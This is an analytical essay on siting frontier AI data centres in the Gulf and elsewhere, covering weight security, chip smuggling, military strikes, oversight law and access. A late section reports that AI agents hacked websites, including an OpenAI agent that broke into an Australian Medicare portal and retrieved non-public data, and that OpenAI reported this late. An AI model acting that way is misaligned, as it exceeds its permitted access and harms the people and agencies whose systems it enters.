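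The three premises count against the site, though not equally. Premise 1 is stronger here than in most countries because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the company building the campus. He therefore has influence over the building, some of the chips and the state's security services. On premise 2, the UAE is not a liberal democracy by any measure. Premise 3 gives the objection little weight for the first 200 megawatts but considerably more for the full campus.

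OpenAI's best defence may be one of its own principles, keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States. If Stargate UAE only answered customers' requests, and the largest training runs stayed in America, Emirati officials would have less to obstruct. But the site would still hold copies of the model weights, and the limit on its use would have to cover research inference as well as training.

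### Hosting, selling and taking investment

A developer can sell to an autocracy's government or take its money without putting a data centre there. In a leaked memo of 20 July 2025, Amodei treated these three choices separately, though critics often treat them as one moral question.

In the memo, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more in available capital, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). He admitted that the investment would enrich dictators. The Decoder quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on.

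Anthropic's CEO opposed large training clusters in the Middle East even as he planned to seek investment from Gulf states, because he thought the clusters would put part of AI's supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. WIRED reported in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* that he wanted a narrow, "purely financial" investment that would give the investors no leverage over the company.

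| Dealing | Example | What the foreign government gains | Do the premises condemn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Stargate UAE | Physical reach over chips and weights | Yes, other things being equal |
| Selling | OpenAI's services for Emirati public administration | Use of the AI, which the seller can withdraw | No, but the evidence about repression may |
| Taking investment | Gulf money in Anthropic | Profit, and sometimes influence | Only if the money brings power over the company |

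Amodei's distinction is consistent with the argument. Premise 1 is about physical control, which a shareholder without special rights does not have. Premise 3 may even support taking the money, if an American developer spends it on data centres in democracies. Someone who thinks enriching a dictator is wrong in itself can still object, but that objection is to complicity and would apply equally to buying Gulf oil.

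Investors can still gain power over a company without any formal rights. A company that expects to need another $10 billion next year has a reason to avoid offending potential investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, joined another in February 2026. If either fund made further investment conditional on Anthropic building a training cluster in its country, the investment would no longer be purely financial, and Amodei would have to choose between the money and his objection to building there.

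The risk of selling AI to a government depends on the buyer and the use. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, announced a partnership to plan oil production with AI. Abu Dhabi investment firms also signed agreements with OpenAI that cover AI in public administration. Software that schedules oil wells does little to help a government silence its critics. A system that reads citizens' applications and complaints could help much more, and it would be just as useful to the security services if it ran on servers in Paris.

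The UAE now hosts OpenAI, buys from it and, through MGX, invests in it. An official who wanted a favour from the company could mention the power supply, the next contract or the next funding round, and would not need to threaten to withhold any of them.

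## Security: whether a like-minded host protects AI better

The argument for democratic hosts mostly concerns what the host itself might do to a frontier site. But spies, smugglers and enemy armies can also harm the site, and a country with free elections and honest judges may be unable to stop them.

The Brookings paper sorts the dangers of foreign sites into four groups: theft and sabotage, the host's legal powers, long-term dependency, and physical attack. It mentions chips mainly as a target for theft, but chip smuggling does a different kind of harm from model theft and is worth treating as a fifth threat. The paper sets out the questions but does not yet rate any country. Brookings plans to compare hosts and workloads in later papers, with funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad.

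A shared-values test is useful against a threat only if a host's values help to predict it.

### Theft of the model

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and pass the modified model on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, from cracking passwords to bribing employees to taking over the building by military force. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

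| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack at random | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff | Software that lets employees use the weights but makes copying them hard |
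| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks; weights sealed inside a single building |

The limit on outgoing data works because models are large. Suppose Larkfield's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, and Larkfield would have a much better chance of noticing.

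The level 5 examples come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It considers an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Stopping that attacker would take shielded rooms, five grades of staff vetting and cleared employees who work in pairs. The draft aims to make developers able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and warns that nobody can add such protections to a finished site at short notice. A developer that builds an ordinary data centre now, in any country, may therefore be ruling out level 5 there for years.

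Developers do not publish their security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is too low to stop a determined state. This is one author's judgement, but it fits Anthropic's earlier security commitment. The standard quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods. According to the commentary, Anthropic has since reported some level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

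The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks.

### What a foreign site adds

Many of these risks exist before Larkfield builds anything abroad. A hacker in Beijing can attack its London office as easily as a data centre near Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets in California. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers'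 laptops.

A foreign site adds another copy of the weights, more local staff and contractors, and a government that can enter the building. The staff may also be harder to vet. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreign nationals, so Larkfield might need police and employment records from half a dozen countries to check one maintenance crew.

Some invented numbers show how these risks combine. Suppose spies have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from Larkfield's existing sites, and a separate 10% chance of stealing them from the new one. The total risk is

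1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

so most of the danger was there already. If Larkfield improved its existing sites until their risk was only 2%, the total would be

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 12%

and nearly all of it would come from the new site. The choice of host therefore matters more as the developer's other security improves. At level 3, a developer that refuses a Gulf site for fear of Chinese spies may be worrying about the wrong building.

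How a host country's own spies have behaved, and how well it catches foreign spies, would probably predict theft of model weights better than a democracy score. Democracy may help, because independent courts can restrain intelligence services, and RAND warns that developers will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose services have a history of operations on their own soil. But democracies spy on companies too. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later said that he had set up a unit to spy on American firms. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that American and British agencies had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

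Choosing a site carefully also does little to protect the know-how behind a model. A later RAND report notes that know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people. Most of Larkfield's know-how is in London.

### Diversion of chips

A host's constitution is almost useless for predicting chip smuggling. BIS put Singapore on its list of diversion risks despite the country's excellent courts, and chips are smuggled out of the United States too. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

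The type of hardware matters more than whether the host is like-minded. Brookings notes that a standalone H100 or H200 is portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras' WSE-3, a chip about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. Smugglers would also find it easier to get chips from a reseller with an empty warehouse than from a busy frontier cluster, whose operator would notice any missing chips.

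The host still has to enforce the rules, but its reasons for doing so may have little to do with its values. A monarchy may enforce American export controls strictly because it wants further shipments, while a democracy may resent the controls as unfair to its own companies.

### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers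 in the UAE*.

To guard against accidents, Amazon divides each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, and core storage, database and computing services failed. In one zone, firefighters shut off the backup generators along with the main power, according to an Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media.

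A second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced a missile strike on the Bahrain site, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*, a Czech news report. On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that most customers had already moved, many using backups.

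The two countries' forms of government don't explain why Iran attacked them. Both are close to Iran and host American forces, and Iran would almost certainly have sent drones to attack Bahrain even if it had been a democracy. The Revolutionary Guards claimed that the Bahrain data centre had helped to provide intelligence to the US military, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. Centrum.cz reports that on 31 March Iran declared 18 American technology companies legitimate military targets.

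Democracies can be just as exposed to attack. Amazon's third Middle East cloud region is in Israel, which has competitive elections, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025. South Korea and Finland were both in Tier 1, yet Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea and Finland has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia. The states most likely to bomb an American AI site are not democracies, so it helps little that democracies rarely fight each other.

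Alliances can make a site safer or more likely to be attacked. American forces bring air defences and may deter an attack, but they also draw fire from America's enemies. An American company's name on the building may draw fire too. The cloud company that keeps Emirati officials away from Larkfield's passwords also gives Iran a reason to attack the site.

Better construction can reduce the damage. The UAE has considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Brookings doubts that reinforced walls, jamming or air defence would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones, which could also attack the power supply outside the fence. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that the war was no reason to stop building in the Gulf, because Ukraine had kept its computing infrastructure running under fire. Some companies seem less sure.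 The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus more than a year after the announcement.

### Seizure and compelled access

A host's values help most in predicting what its own officials will do, as the cases of the American steel mills and the Riyadh hotel suggest.

Encryption protects model weights less well against a host country than against a distant hacker. A chip has to hold the weights unencrypted while it computes with them, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips are not built to withstand physical attack. If the host's soldiers entered the data centre without warning, they might capture running machines and have plenty of time to study them. The cloud company's best defence would be to erase the keys and cut the power before the soldiers reached the machines.

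Liberal democracies also make secret demands. In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, according to press reports, and Apple withdrew the feature for British customers the next month. Britain's respect for law didn't prevent the order, but it did allow Apple to challenge it before a tribunal, which refused to keep the whole case secret.

Strategic alignment also affects the risk that a host government will take control of a developer. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It suspended the order in November. The Netherlands has excellent courts, but an American owner would probably have had much less to fear than a Chinese one. A developer should ask both whether it could win in the host's courts and whether the host government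 considers its home country friendly.

### Dependency

A host gains leverage over a developer as it supplies more of the developer's computing power and as that supply becomes harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips can earn nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At that rate, a host that disconnected a 1-gigawatt site would cost the operator about $2 billion a month in revenue and delay its customers' research.

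Friendly democracies also use this kind of leverage. In March 2025, the Canadian province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on electricity exports to three American states during a tariff dispute, then suspended it a day later. An elected leader might have more reason than a monarch to use such leverage if voters are angry.

Brookings compares the problem with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. It suggests that if training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States might have to make new commitments to defend them. Taiwan is a liberal democracy, but relying on it is still risky. A cap on any one country's share, like the Diffusion Rule's 7% for Tier 2 countries, limits dependency more directly than a values test, but it should also apply to close partners.

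### Safeguards on the Gulf sites

The American and Gulf governments hope that conditions on the sites can make up for doubts about the hosts. The table separates what the parties have announced from the evidence an outsider would need.

| Safeguard | What the parties have announced | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| American operators | American cloud companies will use most of the Abu Dhabi campus, while G42 gets chips of its own | Who holds the passwords and who can enter the halls |
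| Staff vetting | G42 and Humain must meet security requirements to buy chips | The vetting rules, who applies them and how many people fail |
| Chip tracking | G42 and Humain must report to the US government, which has an export control officer in the UAE | A count of chips on site that matches the shipping records |
| Removal of Chinese equipment | G42 has cut its ties with Huawei | An inspection of the network, including suppliers' equipment |

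The last column is mostly empty. When it announced the G42 and Humain purchases, the Commerce Department called the security and reporting requirements rigorous but did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether they include staff vetting. In May 2024 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that the company was considering a "vault within a vault" for its Emirati data centres, with the AI chips in a separate area that few people could enter. That would be a sensible design, but the interview is not evidence that anyone built it.

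BIS has vouched for Emirati cooperation against smuggling, but its assessment is not independent because it also negotiated and approved these arrangements. Until recently there was also little to inspect. In Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026), Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the government had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to G42 and none had arrived by May.

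Tracking chips' locations would be the easiest safeguard to verify from a distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a correctly signed reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would rule out China but not Iran. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to check chips' locations. Such a check can't show who is using the chip, and it is unclear from the announced terms whether the Gulf buyers must use one.

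Removing Huawei from one company also does not remove it from the whole country. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, points out that Emirati state funds still invest in China and that Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. She adds that it is unclear whether Humain works with a resident American export officer, as the UAE does.

If these safeguards work as described, they would make theft and smuggling harder without requiring anyone to trust the host's values. They don't protect against missiles, and they depend on the host's continued consent, because the Emirati government could quickly expel the American engineers and the export officer.

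### Why training needs stricter siting

The same country may be a reasonable place for one kind of work and a bad place for another.

| Work at the site | If spies copy the weights | If the site is destroyed or cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | A rival gets a model that nobody else has yet | The developer may lose months unless it has another large cluster free |
| Research with the best unreleased model | A rival gets the same model, and perhaps the research | Research slows, but copies elsewhere survive |
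| Answering customers with an older model | A rival gets a model that is already behind | Customers' requests go to another site, perhaps with delays |

Training also concentrates more in one place, because thousands of chips work on one unfinished model alongside the code and methods that produced it. The developer can save copies of the model elsewhere as it trains, which protects against missiles but gives spies more copies to find. Training doesn't need to happen near customers, so a developer loses little by being selective about the location, apart from cheap power and a quick start.

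Inference has its own weakness because it has to stay connected to the outside world. If Larkfield's Paris site normally sends out 5 megabytes of answers a second, a cap set at that rate would still let a thief remove 2 terabytes in under five days. A level 5 network with no outside connections could not serve the public. So if Paris ran Larkfield's best model, its location would have to meet criteria as strict as the training cluster's, even if it did only inference.

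How strict to be should therefore depend first on which weights are on the machines, and then on how hard the work would be to restart elsewhere. By both measures, Larkfield has assigned the wrong work to each site. It keeps its unfinished and most valuable models near Abu Dhabi, within range of Iranian missiles, and uses the Paris site to answer customers' questions.

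## Oversight: who can inspect, sue and report

The guards and encrypted servers that protect Larkfield's models from thieves also keep out people who want to check what the company is doing. Oversight means outsiders can find out what a company does and hold it accountable for any harm it causes. It has five parts: a regulator that can enter buildings and demand documents, independent courts, a free press, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a legislature that can summon executives.

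Liberal democracies usually have all five parts of oversight, but most of these parts can work from a different country than the one with the data centre. Oversight may therefore add less to the case for choosing democracies as hosts than it seems to.

| Part of oversight | Place that matters most | Larkfield's position |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the site | Where the data centre is | Other governments need Emirati consent to enter the training site |
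| Demanding documents | Where the company is based or sells | The United States can demand them from the head office, and the EU can make them a condition of selling there |
| Courts | Where the wrong happened and where the company has assets | A French customer could sue in France over the finished model, but a claim about training might belong in the Emirates |
| Press | Where staff can talk and journalists can publish | A researcher in London could talk to a British newspaper |
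| Whistleblower protection | Where the person works | British law protects the researcher much better than Emirati law protects a technician at the training site |
| Legislature | Where the executives live | Congress can compel the chief executive to testify, while the French parliament can usually only invite her |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk capital into its territory than one that serves it from another continent. Inspectors can get into a local site more easily, but an inspector at Larkfield's training site would mostly see racks of machines. She could count the chips and measure their electricity use, which would help her check whether Larkfield had kept a promise to stop a training run. To find out what the model can do, she would need Larkfield's test results and access to the model itself, and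 Larkfield could provide both from London.

Whistleblowing depends more on where the site is. A technician near Abu Dhabi might be the only person to notice an unrecorded shipment of chips or a night visit by soldiers, and Larkfield's documents would not mention anything its managers didn't know about. Emirati law makes it a crime to disclose secrets learned at work, and a foreign worker's right to live in the country usually depends on keeping the job.

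### Laws that ignore the training site

The EU's AI Act applies to Larkfield because it offers its models in the EU, and its duties under the Act would be the same if it moved its training from Abu Dhabi to Texas. It must keep technical documents about each model, including how much computing power and energy the training used. It must also publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

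The Act adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through remote access, and order a company to withdraw a model from the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

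California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law also bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger, if their work involves the risk of such incidents. It makes no exception for models trained abroad, though California would struggle to enforce it against a company with no business in the state.

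The two laws differ on models that a developer uses only internally. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If Larkfield used its best model only for its own research, the Commission would have little authority over it. This is a serious gap, because a developer's most capable model may be one it hasn't released.

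### Getty Images and the missing British server

Where a model was trained can decide a copyright case. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability was a British company with developers in Britain, but it had trained the model on computers outside Britain. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this fatal to Getty's main claim.

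British copyright law covers copying in Britain. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures during training and development, but denied doing so in the UK. Getty hoped to show that Stability's British staff had made copies on British machines, but Stability had kept limited records, and Getty failed to follow up some new leads properly before the trial. Stability's witnesses then testified that all the work was done on cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody had needed to download the training data to a British computer.

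Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in June 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty admitted it had no evidence of training in the UK. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Getty insisted in its closing submissions that the acts it complained of had occurred, but said that no Stability witness could give clear evidence about how training had taken place. By both accounts, Getty couldn't prove its case. Stability controlled the people and records that might have helped.

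Getty pursued its training claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so the High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), did not decide whether training on copyrighted pictures without permission is lawful in Britain. In a later ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge had the order record this history so that nobody could suggest she had ruled on those claims. Getty won part of its trade mark claim, which concerned watermarks in images the model produced. The judge found enough activity in the UK for that claim, although the training had happened abroad.

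Getty's appeal could make where a model is trained less important. British law also forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include something made abroad if making it in Britain would have broken copyright. Getty argued that the model was such a copy. The High Court disagreed because the model does not store the pictures, but gave Getty permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November. If Getty wins, a developer that trains abroad could still be liable for bringing the model into Britain.

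Larkfield, with its researchers in London and its chips near Abu Dhabi, is in much the same position as Stability. A British photographer who sued it in London would have to show that it had copied her pictures in Britain. American copyright law is also mostly territorial, so it might not cover training in the Emirates either, unless Larkfield had first copied the pictures in the United States. Most of Stable Diffusion's training took place in the United States, so Getty was able to bring a separate case there.

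Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act says that a developer selling a general-purpose model in the EU should comply with the Act's copyright duties wherever the copying for training took place. It is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training in a country with weaker copyright rules. But a recital only explains a law and creates no duties itself. The binding article requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and lawyers disagree about whether that extends EU copyright to copying in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. The Commission enforces the article, so a photographer can complain to the Commission but can't use the article to claim damages for copying abroad.

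### Do lenient countries attract developers?

If the training site affects which rules apply, developers may choose sites with weak rules, and governments that want data centres may compete by weakening their rules.

Delays are expensive enough to make the worry plausible. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million over its life, more than half of what it would lose without typical state tax incentives. A government could therefore offer developers a valuable benefit by skipping a three-month safety inspection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe American developers avoiding political and bureaucratic obstacles by building in friendly states. But their evidence is about permits for land and power, and doesn't show that any developer has moved a cluster to escape safety rules.

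Shipping has had this problem for much longer. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners and crews. Together they register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. Registries want the fees, and an owner who dislikes one registry's inspectors can move to another, so registries have an incentive to be lenient.

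In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France bore much of the damage but had no control over Liberia's registry. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum on a common system for inspecting foreign ships in their ports. Their inspectors check ships against international safety treaties, detain dangerous ones, and share the results. The authorities can ban repeat offenders from all their ports. They also rank registries by how often their ships are detained, and inspect ships from low-ranked registries more often.

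Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff estimated from Swedish records for 1996 to 2001 that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at a ship's next inspection by roughly 60% (*On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, 2008). Elizabeth DeSombre found in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that some open registries had raised their standards because owners wanted to avoid detentions and boycotts, which she described as a race to the middle. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the Paris inspectors' list of good performers for years, so an open registry doesn't by itself make a country's ships unsafe.

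The EU's AI Act works somewhat like port inspection, because a developer must meet EU standards to reach EU customers, whatever the rules are where it trains its models. The Act is a weaker check because governments have no agreed standard for a safe frontier model, whereas port inspectors enforce detailed treaties that most shipping countries have accepted. A developer can also benefit from an unreleased model by using it for research, while an unsafe ship usually has to enter a port to earn money. Port inspection has a similar gap. Hundreds of old tankers now carry sanctioned oil and mostly avoid strict ports, so European inspectors rarely board them.

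Liberia's ship registry improved mainly because foreign ports could turn its ships away. The comparison with shipping supports strict rules on selling models, and some way to check training sites that host governments won't check. It gives little support for judging a host by its form of government.

### Do authoritarian states hide failures?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe under authoritarian governments, because officials suppress dissent and subordinates avoid reporting bad news. They cite Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea, and quote Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who wrote that authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems". They give little evidence for the link to AI, so the strength of their argument depends largely on what their examples show.

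Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities began evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat about 36 hours later, without telling the world. On the morning of 28 April, radiation set off alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

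The secrecy before the explosion did more harm than those two days of silence. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had a serious accident in 1975, and tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Chernobyl's operators got no proper warning about either. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably helped cause the explosion. A free press or a protected whistleblower might have made the flaw public in time, so the case does support the argument.

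Democracies have hidden nuclear failures too. After a reactor fire at Windscale in northern England in October 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the official inquiry, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public could not read it until 1988. In 2000 an American inspector told Japan's government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company had concealed cracks in one of its reactors, and officials passed his name to the company. The government revealed the company's falsified records two years later.

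Better evidence comes from comparing many countries. In *Democracy and Transparency* (2011), James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland found that democracies were more likely than other governments to report economic data to the World Bank. High inflation is very different from an AI accident, but governments have similar reasons to hide both. The claim is therefore reasonable as a tendency, though a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular laboratory is hiding something.

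American developers disclosed security failures in 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review old records with about 7,000 GPUs. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked other organisations' websites. These disclosures embarrassed both companies and are evidence that commercial developers do not always hide their failures.

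But OpenAI began its review only after news broke that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it chose when to tell the others. This record is also hard to compare with that of Chinese developers, because outsiders cannot count incidents that stay hidden.

### What Australia found out

Australia was one of the countries OpenAI had to tell. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to reconstruct what the agent did. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and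 non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, after a further nine-day delay within the government.

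Australia had no way to detect the breach comparable to the instruments that alerted Sweden to Chernobyl. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law would clearly have helped. Both define reportable incidents mainly by serious harm, or by loss of control that creates a serious danger, and both require reports only to authorities in their own jurisdictions. An incident in which an agent read files on a statistics server in Canberra and injured nobody would probably not be reportable under either law.

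The hearing still produced an apology from Kwon, who flew in from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. An Anthropic executive told the same inquiry that his company knew of no such incidents involving Australian government websites. In 2024, by contrast, an Australian Senate committee complained that large technology companies had avoided its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

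OpenAI probably cooperated because it had offended a government whose goodwill it wanted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in the United States. The inquiry also had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites seemed normal and involved only public information. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five government websites.

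Australia's institutions got more information from their own government. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. ABC News, the public broadcaster, had also obtained OpenAI's original email. The documents show that the security chief at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so officials in a democracy also wanted to control the news. The officials could not keep their messages private, but nobody in Australia could force OpenAI to release its internal messages.

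Australia has a legal claim based on the breach's effects, because the hacked server was Australian. The government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to require reporting of AI-related security incidents. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting duty would have helped more than hosting the machines, because police had no reason to seek a warrant until September. With one, they could have seized the agent's logs the same day if it had run in a Sydney data centre.

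## Access: who can use AI that is built elsewhere

Most countries will never host a frontier cluster, but their people may still want to use frontier AI, and their governments may want a say in how developers build it. If a country could get both without hosting a data centre, it would lose little by failing a shared-values test.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to AI" can mean using finished models, using compute, having the model weights, or having a say in development decisions. The table shows how much of each the Emirati government gets solely because Larkfield trains near Abu Dhabi.

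| Kind of access | Example | What comes with the site | What the host must bargain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | A hospital in Dubai uses Larkfield's model over the internet | Nothing | A contract, and American permission if export controls cover the model |
| Compute | An Emirati university trains its own model | Nothing, because the cloud company decides who rents the chips | A reserved share of the chips |
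| Model weights | An Emirati agency runs its own copy | A chance to seize an encrypted copy | A licence and the keys |
| Decisions about development | Emirati officials help to choose a model's safety tests | Power to obstruct the project and to make rules for the site | A board seat, a treaty or a promise from Larkfield |

Hosting therefore brings little access by itself, but it gives a government something to bargain with. For example, G42 has a reserved share of the UAE's chips, and a country with no site to offer would have struggled to get such terms.

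A host might also use its laws to influence which AI systems reach the world market. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), suggest that it could do this by forbidding a training run until auditors had certified the algorithms and data. Larkfield could respond by training somewhere else, so a small host would probably have this influence only if other hosts had similar rules.

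### The fairness objection

A shared-values test would keep most of the say over frontier AI, and much of the income from it, within a group of mostly rich states. All 18 members of the Diffusion Rule's Tier 1 were rich. People elsewhere would depend on systems designed abroad under foreign laws. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the political part of this objection in Shanghai in July 2026, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table".

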